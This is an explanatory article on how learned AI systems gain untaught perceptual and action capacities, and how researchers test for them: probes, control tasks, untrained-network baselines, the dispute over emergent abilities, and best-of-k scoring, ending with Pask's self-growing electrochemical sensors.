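# New perceptual and action capacities in learned AI systems

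## What counts as a new capacity to perceive or act?

Veo 3 is a Google DeepMind model that generates video from text and pictures. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) asked it to turn photographs into black outlines of the edges in them. It did so fairly well, although they say nobody had trained it to find edges.

Learned AI systems sometimes detect features of the world, or do things, that their makers did not set out to teach them. How significant this is depends on what "detect" and "do" mean, and on exactly what the makers left out.

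A *perceptual capacity* is a system's ability to let its behaviour depend on some feature of the world, so that the behaviour would change if the feature changed. This requires neither experience nor anything like human sight, so a thermostat has a perceptual capacity for temperature. An *action capacity* is a system's ability to bring about a kind of outcome reliably rather than by luck. For example, a robot arm has the capacity to right fallen cups if it rights nearly every cup, rather than one in fifty. The *effective range* of a system is everything it can detect or bring about with its sensors, learned representations and tools together. A capacity is new relative to some baseline, usually what the designers provided, sometimes what the same system could do before it got a tool or more training.

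People can disagree about what counts as "reliably enough". Wiedemer and colleagues ran Veo 3 twelve times on each of 62 tasks, and took any success as a sign of ability and a success rate near 1 as a sign of reliability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) set a stricter standard. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (they use quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents). Their standard seems better. Wiedemer and colleagues also used a set of visual analogy puzzles in which random choice would succeed a third of the time, so an occasional success means little. On the puzzles that involved reflection or rotation, Veo 3 did worse than chance.

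Harding and Sharadin add that a claim about an ability is indefinite until someone states what counts as success and on which cases. Their example is whether a man named Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him on Yuan dynasty vases helps answer this only to the extent that Yuan and Ming vases are alike.

A claim also has to specify what counts as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat everything around it, including the software that feeds it text and picks its output, as background conditions. Effective range draws a much wider boundary. Either choice is workable, but a result for the wider system may not hold for the narrower one. For example, users reach Veo 3 through an interface in which a separate language model rewrites their instructions. Wiedemer and colleagues think this rewriter probably supplied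 the solutions when the system solved Sudoku puzzles. They treated the two components as one system and checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve several of the key tasks, including mazes.

### Terms from machine learning

Most of these systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units. A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and passes them from layer to layer through connections of adjustable strength until the last layer produces an output. Training adjusts these strengths over many examples to improve a score, and the rule that computes the score is the *training objective*. Many image and video generators are trained on denoising, in which engineers add random noise to a picture or clip and score the network on how well it removes the noise. The objective defines success but doesn't specify the internal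 process the network uses to achieve it.

A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes its input. For example, activity that varies with the boundary between a bicycle and the wall behind it helps a network restore a noisy picture of the bicycle, and may then be available for other purposes. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) starts from the idea that a generator that produces realistic scenes has to encode something about objects and geometry, so it may already hold much of what perception requires. Researchers can look for such encodings with a probe, a small model trained to read a feature from a network's internal activity.

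*Zero-shot* use means that a system performs a task from instructions alone, without training examples of that task. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by rewarding outcomes and leaves it to find the behaviour that achieves them. The standard example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaZero reached superhuman play without human data, using only the rules of the game and a simple learning algorithm. The program was rewarded for winning and developed its strategies during training.

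A *vision-language model* takes images and text and produces text, so it can, for instance, answer a question about a photograph. A *vision-language-action model* is a vision-language model extended to output robot movements.

### Three strengths of "not programmed"

In the weakest sense, a capacity is new if nobody wrote a rule for the behaviour. This is true of almost everything a trained network does, including what its makers trained it to do. For example, a network that learned from a million labelled photographs of cats contains no hand-written rule for recognising cats.

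A behaviour is more interesting if the system was not explicitly trained to produce it. Wiedemer and colleagues make this kind of claim about Veo 3. They list classic vision tasks that it can perform, including edge detection and separating objects from their background, and state that video models are explicitly trained for only one of them, denoising. A reader can assess such a claim from a description of the training if it covers every stage. Developers often follow the main training run with further rounds on more specific tasks, which a summary of the main run would not include.

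The strongest claim is that the training data contained no examples of the task. A researcher can make this claim sincerely and still be wrong, because a large collection of pictures and clips from the web may happen to contain something close to the task. Veo 3 separated objects from their background better when the instruction asked for a green background than for a white one (best overlap scores of 0.74 and 0.66 out of 1). Wiedemer and colleagues suggest this may be because green screens are widely used. If so, the training clips in effect included some worked examples of the task.

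A claim that a model was never trained for a task can be false, as it was for Qwen-Image-Edit, Alibaba's openly released image editor. Liu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, asked it and two other editors to repaint photographs as depth maps, with near surfaces bright and far ones dark. They reported that all three recovered relative depth without depth supervision. *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (2026) also describes Qwen-Image-Edit as untrained for depth estimation. But the developers had already reported in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) that they used DepthPro, a specialist depth model, as a teacher during training. Di and colleagues therefore treat the editor's depth scores as close to those of a supervised model. The scores are consistent with this. In their test on indoor photographs, the editor's average relative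 error was 5.6%, compared with 11% to 13% for the other general-purpose generators that managed the task.

This does not settle the question for the other two editors. One of them, LongCat-Image-Edit, did better than Qwen-Image-Edit on indoor photographs from the same collection in a test by Liu and colleagues. They argue that an ability shared by independently trained editors probably comes from image-editing training itself. The argument is reasonable if the three training sets did not all include depth examples, which still needs to be checked.

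People outside a laboratory can rarely check whether a capacity is new, because developers disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the least disclosed subjects, and no company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Openly released models can have the same problem, since a company can publish a model's weights without its training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30 on the index.

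Di and colleagues work around the problem by choosing tests that are unlikely to have training examples. Hardly anyone has traced the outlines of objects in manga, so few training sets can contain many such tracings. When asked to mark out a described object on manga pages, the image generator Nano Banana 2 scored 55 out of 100 for overlap, while the best specialist system scored 18. This is decent evidence of an ability that goes beyond the model's training examples, though its training data could still have included similar tracings.

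### Two meanings of "emergent"

Researchers call abilities of all these kinds "emergent", and they use the same word for something else, namely an ability that appears suddenly as models get bigger. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, give a careful definition of emergence with scale. A capability is emergent along some axis, such as the amount of data, computing power or network size, if three things hold:

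- performance improves nonlinearly on a task that requires the capability;
- several tasks show such improvement at the same time;
- the network acquires a structure underlying the data that is instrumental to the capability, and the jump in performance goes together with the learning of that structure.

The emergence of a new capacity can be compared to a phase change in physics. When a liquid freezes, several of its properties change at once because a crystal lattice has formed. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on an artificial language and found that performance on narrower tasks began to rise sharply once the networks had learned the grammar and which words can go together.

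Work on self-supervised learning (training on raw data without labels) often calls capabilities "emergent" when they arise without explicit supervision. This property is the one that matters for untaught perception and action. Here, a capacity is emergent if it is present without having been an explicit target of design or training. Whether it appears suddenly with scale is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

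Sudden improvement and a lack of direct training don't always occur together. In the artificial-language experiments, the networks improved suddenly at tasks they were trained on. Veo 3 may show the reverse, gradual improvement at a task it wasn't trained on. Within ten attempts, it solved 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2, but two models are too few to establish whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

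Researchers also dispute whether the jumps are real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that they result from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear when partly correct answers get partial credit. Lubana and colleagues reply that partial credit can also mislead. If the right answer to a sum is 21, for example, a measure that compares digits gives 22 and 11 the same score, although 22 is off by one and 11 by ten. They also cite work in which smooth measures still show sudden gains. That seems enough to reject the view that every jump is an artefact of scoring, but it does not show that any particular jump is genuine.

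### Four ways to extend sensing

Peter Cariani (1998) gave the most useful account of where an untaught capacity can come from. He described four strategies that an organism or a machine could use to enlarge the set of distinctions it can make.

*Prosthesis* puts a device between the existing sensors and the world. A Geiger counter turns radiation, which people cannot sense, into audible clicks. The ear is unchanged, but some of the sounds reaching it now depend on radiation.

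In *active measurement*, a system acts to change what its sensors receive. A child who pokes an object to see whether it moves learns something that looking alone would not have revealed. Meanwhile, the child can't use that hand for anything else, so in Cariani's terms the system trades freedom of movement for freedom of sensing.

*Construction of new sensors* adds a new channel. The immune system does this continually by producing varied antibodies and multiplying those that bind best to an invader. Cariani knew of only one family of artificial examples, the electrochemical devices that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the late 1950s.

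*Internal sensing* does not change the system's interface with the world. The system makes a detailed internal copy of its input and forms new detectors on that copy as tasks require them. Cariani had nervous systems in mind, in which groups of neurons come to respond to a particular pattern of activity and then switch behaviour accordingly. The learned representations of a trained network fit this description fairly well, because the camera stays the same while training changes which patterns in its signal affect the output.

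An example in the same paper shows why a new distinction can matter so much. A machine has to sort As from Bs using two measurements of each letter. When the letters are plotted on those measurements, they are so mixed together that no straight line separates them. Adding a third measurement, whether the letter is plain or outlined, makes the plot three-dimensional, and a plane can then separate the As from the Bs. Cariani concludes that, in general, if the features provided lack the necessary information, no amount of computation on them will help. Ordinarily, a human designer then has to notice the failure and supply a better feature. A machine that could find the feature itself would have what he calls a degree of *epistemic autonomy*, because it would no longer depend on its designer to foresee which distinctions the problem needs. The autonomy is partial, since the designer may still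 decide what counts as good performance.

Cariani says less about action, but he remarks that effectors (the parts through which a system acts) determine its primitive actions much as sensors determine its primitive distinctions, and that tools extend them. His scheme extends to action fairly easily. A stick that lets a robot reach a high shelf is a prosthesis for the arm. The counterpart of active measurement is using existing limbs in a new way, such as bracing an object against a wall because the gripper cannot hold it. A system might also build itself a new effector, or learn internally to combine movements it could already make into a new skill. Its motors limit the skills it can gain by such learning, since planning can only select and combine what the motors can do.

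### The data-processing inequality

For perception a theorem states the corresponding limit. Let Z be the feature of the world that is of interest, X the signal from a system's sensors, and f(X) the result of any computation on that signal. Then

I(Z; f(X)) ≤ I(Z; X).

Here I(Z; X) is the *mutual information* between Z and X, which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Z. It equals H(Z) − H(Z|X), where H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The inequality means that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about the world. The inequality holds because X determines f(X). Knowing both therefore gives no more information about Z than knowing X alone, so I(Z; X, f(X)) = I(Z; X). The left-hand side also equals I(Z; f(X)) + I(Z; X | f(X)), and the last term cannot be negative, so I(Z; f(X)) ≤ I(Z; X).

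Suppose a box is either red or blue and either heavy or light, with all four combinations equally likely. There are two bits to learn about it. A camera provides one bit, the colour, but no analysis of the picture can reveal the weight. Lifting the box provides that second bit.

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, says that processing can reduce the effect of noise and make a calculation feasible, but is no substitute for adequate data. This seems to conflict with the success of deep learning, since networks only process data. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain the puzzle with an encrypted message. To someone with unlimited computing power, the encrypted text and the plain text carry the same information, but to any real reader the encrypted text is close to worthless until someone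 deciphers it. Deciphering adds no information about the world but makes the existing information usable, and Xu and colleagues define a measure of usable information that can rise with computation. Similarly, the pixels of a photograph may determine how far away a wall is, but in a form that no simple rule can use, and a network's layers turn them into a form that a simple rule can use. Finzi and colleagues give much the same explanation, that computation appears to create information because real observers have limited computing power.

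Training on millions of pictures teaches a network how scenes generally look, which helps it interpret the pixels in a new picture. But those pixels are its only source of information about the particular wall and room shown, unless the room happened to be in the training data.

Internal sensing changes f, and it can succeed only where the signal already contains the information the task needs. Prosthesis, active measurement and new sensors change X, so they can add missing information. It is not always obvious which has changed. A robot that drives up to a sign and photographs it again has a new X, while a program that enlarges part of a stored photograph is only computing on the old one. But if the network had received a shrunken copy of that photograph, the enlarged detail is new to the network, even though the system already had it on disk.

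## How can one tell that a system has gained a capacity?

Suppose a network that learned to name objects in photographs also responds differently to three dots and to six. It may be detecting number, or only the amount of ink, since six dots usually cover more of the picture than three. It may have responded this way before training, or the counting may have happened in the researchers' analysis rather than in the network. Tests of behaviour are the easiest to run, but they don't rule out most of these explanations. The strongest methods change something inside the system or cut off one of its sources of information.

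### Behaviour on tasks held out of training

Researchers usually start by testing a system on cases they kept out of its training. How much this shows depends on how far the new cases differ from the old ones. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to classify 9,600 pictures of dots and other shapes by how many they contained, with sixteen possible answers between 1 and 30. On new pictures made in the same way, its accuracy was 95.6%. When they made the sizes of the shapes vary 50% more, accuracy fell to 64.2%. The network still did well with up to four shapes and got worse as the number rose. The first test alone would have made the network's capacity seem much more general than it was.

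A test also has to separate the feature from the cues that usually vary with it. If a researcher keeps the total area of the dots constant, each dot gets smaller as the number rises, and a network can use dot size instead of number. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, gave networks and people the same comparison task. They chose the pictures so that they could measure how much features such as area and density contributed to the answers. Measuring these contributions seems better than trying to hold every other cue constant, which is impossible.

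Success on well-chosen new cases is good evidence that a system has a capacity in those conditions. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the capacity, because another instruction might have worked, as asking for a green background did for Veo 3. Neither result reveals much about where the capacity came from.

### Usable information

To find out more, researchers look at whether a network's internal activity contains usable information about the feature. Showing that it contains information in Shannon's sense is not enough, because this is often trivially true. A picture of six dots determines that there are six, and so does any lossless internal copy of the picture. Xu and colleagues propose a measure that defines usable information precisely.

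Let Y be the feature of interest and X the signal or internal activity from which someone wants to read it. Choose a family V of permitted readers, where each reader f takes a value x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible value y of the feature. The uncertainty that remains for the best reader in the family is

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

The cost −log₂ f[x](y) is small when a reader gives the true value a high probability and large when it is confident and wrong. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for readers that receive no signal. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the signal allows:

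I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues require that readers be free to ignore the signal, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

For example, let A and B be two independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let X be the pair (A, B) and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Y is 1 half the time, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about Y before X is known. X determines Y completely, so the mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit.

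If only linear readers are allowed, a reader computes a score, w₁A + w₂B + c, and converts it into a probability that Y is 1 with an S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which a score of zero means 50%. The reader needs high scores for (0,1) and (1,0), which are c + w₂ and c + w₁, and low scores for (0,0) and (1,1), which are c and c + w₁ + w₂. But each pair of scores adds up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, so raising the total of the scores that should be high raises the total of the others by the same amount. Because the loss is a convex function of the score, the reader loses at least as much on the wrong cases as it gains on the right ones, and it can do no better than answer 50% every time. One bit of uncertainty about Y remains, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

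Suppose a network has a layer that computes the exclusive-or of A and B. A linear reader of that layer can bring its uncertainty as close to zero as one likes by putting a large enough weight on one number. The usable information has therefore risen to 1 bit, while the Shannon information has stayed at 1 bit throughout.

The zero in this example depends on which readers are allowed. A reader that draws a straight line and can assign any probability to each side gets 0.31 bits by separating (0,0) from the other three combinations. A statement that a network "contains" some information is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reader.

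### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a reader of this kind that researchers train on examples. If the probe is itself a network with a hidden layer, it can learn to compute the exclusive-or, so its success would not show whether the network under study had computed it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from internal activity that preserves the network's input.

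Their remedy is to give the probe a second task, which the probe has to learn itself. They studied ELMo, a language network that represents each word in a sentence by a list of numbers, and trained probes to read off parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared. Knowledge of English doesn't help with this, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

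| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with the large hidden layer scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so almost all of its extra power went into memorising. When Hewitt and Liang used probes to identify which word in a sentence another word depends on, one probe scored higher on the random task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

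Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent parts of speech better. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do well on the first layer because each word's identity is easy to read there, which helps them to memorise.

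Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random version is unlike real language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has one fixed tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is then pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where control tasks were misleading. Its method, which obtains the tags by prompting the language model itself, scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random tags are unrelated to what the network represents. This assumption fails because a random tag depends on the word, and the network represents the word.

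Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the feature is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, interprets it in roughly this way. High selectivity from a simple probe is fairly good evidence that the feature is available in a usable form, but no probe can show that the network uses it. A perceptual capacity, by definition, requires the network's behaviour to depend on the feature, and a probe's output is not the network's behaviour.

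### Comparison with an untrained network

When a simple probe does well, one can test whether training is responsible by repeating the whole analysis on the same network with random connection strengths. Even a random network's activity carries information about its input. An image network, for example, typically slides small filters across the picture and keeps the positive results, so its activity will depend on edges, contrast and the amount of ink even if the filters are random. A linear probe can sometimes extract a lot of information from that activity.

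If an untrained network does as well on a test as the trained one, training did not produce what the test measured. The capacity may still be real, possibly because of how the designers wired the network. If the trained network does better, training caused the difference, though perhaps not the part of training that the researchers have in mind. Networks that match on one measure may still differ on others, so how much the comparison shows depends on the test.

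### Interventions on activity, sensors and tools

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by silencing some units, or replacing their activity with activity recorded from another input, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If a network relies on certain units to detect number, then replacing their response to three dots with their response to six should change its output to "six". Silencing gives weaker evidence, because almost any damage makes a network perform worse. A drop in performance is stronger evidence if silencing the same number of other units does less harm, and if the drop is confined to the ability being tested.

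Probes and interventions can also support each other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) transplanted internal states that arise while a language model reasons in writing, then trained probes to distinguish the states that led to success from those that failed. Since states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, a probe could have scored well by recognising how early a state was. The study therefore trained control probes with the success labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 of the real probes beat their controls, which rules out position as the full explanation. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

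Removing a whole sensor or tool tests the wider system. If a robot can still estimate the weight of boxes after its force sensor is disconnected, it was getting at least some of its information elsewhere, perhaps from how the boxes look. Tests that withhold the image from a vision-language model rely on the same reasoning. Such removals give the most direct evidence about which channel a capacity depends on, and they require no theory of the network's internal activity. A drop in performance after a tool is removed needs some interpretation, because a model that has learned to work with a tool may do worse without it than a model that never had one.

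### Number sense in a network trained on objects

The best-documented dispute about these controls concerns number. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network on about 1.2 million photographs to name the main object in each. It chose the right category out of 1,000 for 49.9% of new photographs. They showed it 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots or other shapes. To separate number from appearance, they used three types of picture. In the first, the dots were roughly the same size. In the second, total area and density stayed constant as the number changed. In the third, the shapes varied but the outline around the group stayed the same.

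A unit in the last layer counted as number-selective if its activity varied significantly with number but not with the type of picture or the interaction between the two. Of 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it, much like neurons previously recorded in monkeys.

Nasr and colleagues also tested whether these units could support a judgement. They froze the network, fed the activity of the selective units into a small second network and trained it to detect whether two pictures contained the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time on new pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. According to earlier theories, number detection relies on units whose activity rises or falls steadily with the number of items. To rule out this mechanism, the researchers silenced all such units in the last three layers, which reduced accuracy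 only to 77%.

The network trained on objects made no judgements about number. A second network made them, after learning from 4,800 pictures with the correct answers supplied. Scientific American's *An AI System Spontaneously Develops Baby-Like Ability to Gauge Big and Small* is therefore wrong to say that the first network could suddenly tell larger amounts from smaller ones without any training. The 81% score shows that a small reader with one hidden layer could use information about number.

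Zhang and Wu reject even the claim about the units. Nasr and colleagues had used seven pictures for each combination of number and picture type. When Zhang and Wu used 20, the share of selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. They conclude that the network has no number sense and that the original finding came from too small a sample.

Their data show this less clearly than they claim. If the units had not responded to number, only about 1% of them should have passed a test at the 1% level (assuming that the test's statistical assumptions hold), but 9.6% passed. There is another explanation for the decline. With more pictures, the test can detect smaller effects of dot size and shape, and any unit with such an effect fails. So the fall to zero probably means that no unit was completely unaffected by appearance. A unit can carry a lot of information about number without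 meeting that standard. Some units can meet it, though, since about 60% of those in the network that Zhang and Wu trained on number itself still passed with 100 pictures per combination. The units in the object network responded to something much less abstract than number.

Their other result weakens the original claim more. They gave the same network random connection strengths, showed it the original number of pictures, and found that 12.8% of its units were number-selective, more than in the trained network. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, also found such units after randomly shuffling the connection strengths within each filtering layer of AlexNet, a well-known object-recognition network. Shuffling is a slightly weaker control than fresh random numbers because it keeps the overall mix of strong and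 weak connections that training produced.

These groups draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same observation. Zhang and Wu conclude that a test is bad if it finds number detectors in a random network, whereas Jang and colleagues conclude that the detectors are real and arise from the wiring. Their interpretation might help to explain why animals with no experience of number tasks already have neurons that respond to number. Neither interpretation supports the earlier suggestion by Nasr and colleagues that number selectivity can arise as a by-product of exposure to natural images. If a network has just as many number-selective units before it has seen any image, their presence afterwards is no evidence that the images produced them.

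*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a later paper from the same laboratory, cites the results from untrained networks as a sign that number detection comes from mechanisms inherent in the visual system. It also reports an intervention of the more convincing kind, in which removing the units tuned to empty pictures specifically impaired judgements of zero. This makes it likely that those units mattered for the judgement, but does not show whether training was needed to produce them.

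Training does seem to matter when the pictures are more complicated. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compared a trained AlexNet with an untrained one and found that the coding of number across a group of units depended on training when the images were real scenes. It suggests that this coding comes from learning to separate objects from their background. This is plausible because dots on a plain background are already separate, so random filters can respond to how many there are. In a photograph of a cluttered kitchen, a network has to find the objects before their number can affect its response.

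A network can also learn an orderly representation of number from a training task that doesn't mention number. In *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, Kondapaneni and Perona (2021) trained a network on pairs of pictures taken before and after an action, with at most three objects in view. The network had to classify the action as adding an object, removing one, or shaking the scene so that the objects moved. It received no object counts, but representing number was useful because the actions differ mainly in whether they change the number of objects.

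Kondapaneni and Perona found that the network placed pictures along a line in order of the number of objects, up to 30, the most they tested. To turn a position on the line into a number, they only had to set the unit of distance, which they took from the gap between pictures with no objects and pictures with one. A standard clustering method, given no labels, also sorted pictures with up to about six objects into separate groups by number. Methods this simple are unlikely to have learned to count by themselves.

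The network's error in naming the action was below 1% for scenes with up to three objects and rose steadily beyond that. A simple decoder outside the network could extract information about larger numbers from its representation, but the part of the network that produced its answers could not make good use of that information. Whether this network can perceive twenty objects therefore depends on whether the decoder counts as part of the system.

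### Are sudden gains real?

Some researchers treat a sudden improvement as the sign that a system has gained a new capacity. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), and LaMDA, a family of Google models, did so until 68 billion. In another test, models had to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and only PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance.

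All-or-nothing scoring could produce such jumps, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step must be right, and errors are independent. Then the chance of a correct answer is the success rate per step raised to the power of 20.

| Success per step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model whose accuracy per step rises steadily from 70% to 90% seems to make little progress on the whole task, but a further rise to 99% lifts its score from 12% to 82%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, describes continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct text, as following a predictable power law across scales.

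Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They measured the probability that models gave to correct answers on six of the tasks and found that it was already rising at scales where the ordinary scores were flat. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a chain of correct steps. Multiple-choice scores also have a threshold, however, which weakens their argument. The probability of the right option can rise smoothly for a long time without changing the score until it exceeds that of the most probable wrong option. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a continuous quantity improves gradually with scale and the test records only whether it has passed a fixed value.

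The jump in results is still real under the scoring argument. For someone who needs a 20-step calculation to come out right, a model that succeeds 82% of the time is much more useful than one that succeeds 12% of the time. But the jump needn't reflect a sudden change inside the model, and a better measure might have given some warning.

However, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that some jumps remain even with continuous scoring. They describe one kind that involves differences between training runs. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some runs acquire the ability and others do not, with few in between. The share of successful runs can rise gradually as models get larger, so that the average over many runs is smooth. But a researcher who trains only one model at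 each size may see a sudden jump whose position is partly luck. Laboratories rarely train their largest models more than once, so they may find this hard to rule out.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked at changes during training instead of across model sizes. It reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary variety, changed abruptly at the same time. The scoring argument does not apply to these measures because none of them depends on a pass mark. However, a sudden change in the words a model produces does not by itself show that the model suddenly gained an ability.

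Some tasks have an unavoidable threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem that a network of the type used in most language models can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the view that emergent abilities are a mirage. The result refutes the claim that no threshold is ever real, but it doesn't show that arithmetic in GPT-3 had a threshold of this kind, because that would require knowing what computation GPT-3 performs.

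Some researchers now ask for evidence about the mechanism behind an apparent new capacity. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends repeating a test with continuous scores, problems of matched difficulty, different prompts and no worked examples in the prompt, then looking for internal measures that start to change before the visible jump in performance. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard from the complexity researchers Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, asking whether a compact internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether intervening on it changes the behaviour, and whether it predicts the behaviour without the details of individual weights. By their account, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested this way.

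The way abilities are scored seems to explain many reported jumps, but a few seem genuine, and the clearest examples of these are in small or artificial systems. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that even without a jump, an ability has still arisen and has causes, although it falls outside Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence.

### Separating "can do" from "does reliably"

Generative models give different answers on different attempts, so researchers have to decide how to combine several attempts into one score. Under *best-of-k* scoring, a system passes a test case if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A stricter rule requires all k attempts to succeed, which has probability p^k. With ten attempts and p = 0.5, the chance of passing is about 99.9% under the first rule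 and 0.1% under the second.

| Success per attempt | At least one of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

Best-of-k tests whether a system can produce the right result at least once in k attempts. It can reveal abilities that a single attempt would miss, but it is a poor measure of reliability. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts. We would expect that score if it had a 14% chance of solving any maze on each attempt, or if it solved 78% of the mazes every time and the others never. Only the results of the individual attempts can distinguish these cases, and only in the second would Veo 3 have a perceptual or action capacity in the sense of reliably solving most of the mazes.

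Evaluators should also compare the score with that of random guessing over the same number of attempts. On a puzzle with three options, random guessing gives at least one right answer in ten tries 98% of the time. The scoring rule also affects whether a gain looks sudden. Best-of-k scoring makes an ability visible in weaker models, while the all-attempts rule makes it appear later and more abruptly.

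Best-of-k assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt and discard the rest. This is easy for a maze, because a simple program can check whether a path crosses a wall. But if a model gives ten different estimates of a distance, nobody can tell which is correct without measuring the distance some other way. And if a robot breaks nine cups before it sets a tenth upright, the damage from the failed attempts remains.

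## Can a machine build a sensor it was not given?

Designers usually decide what a machine can sense by choosing its sensors, such as a camera or a microphone. The machine learns, at most, what to do with their signals. In a few experiments, however, a physical device became sensitive to something nobody had set it up to detect.

### Pask's electrochemical ear

*Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) describes a device Pask made from a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, several small platinum electrodes, and a power supply that could deliver only a limited current. Where the current between electrodes is strongest, iron comes out of the solution and forms a thin thread. The thread conducts better than the liquid, so current tends to keep flowing along it. A thread that carries no current dissolves again. Because the total current is limited, more current through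 one thread leaves less for the others, and over time a branching network settles into a stable shape.

The network also had a simple kind of memory. When the currents to the electrodes changed, a new network began to grow, but the old one tended to grow back if the original currents were restored. The longer the old network had been stable, the faster it grew back.

To train the device, Pask connected some electrodes to an output and increased the current supply when the output was what he wanted. More current allows more growth, so the reward encouraged whatever structure had produced the output. Vibration, temperature, acidity and magnetic fields all affect the threads, so the network could come to depend on any of them if doing so brought more current.

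Bird and Di Paolo report that Pask grew a network that responded to a 50 Hz (cycles per second) tone and, with further training, could distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) that this took about half a day. Pask also grew a network that detected magnetism and another that responded to differences in acidity. If these reports are accurate, the same materials could become three different sensors.

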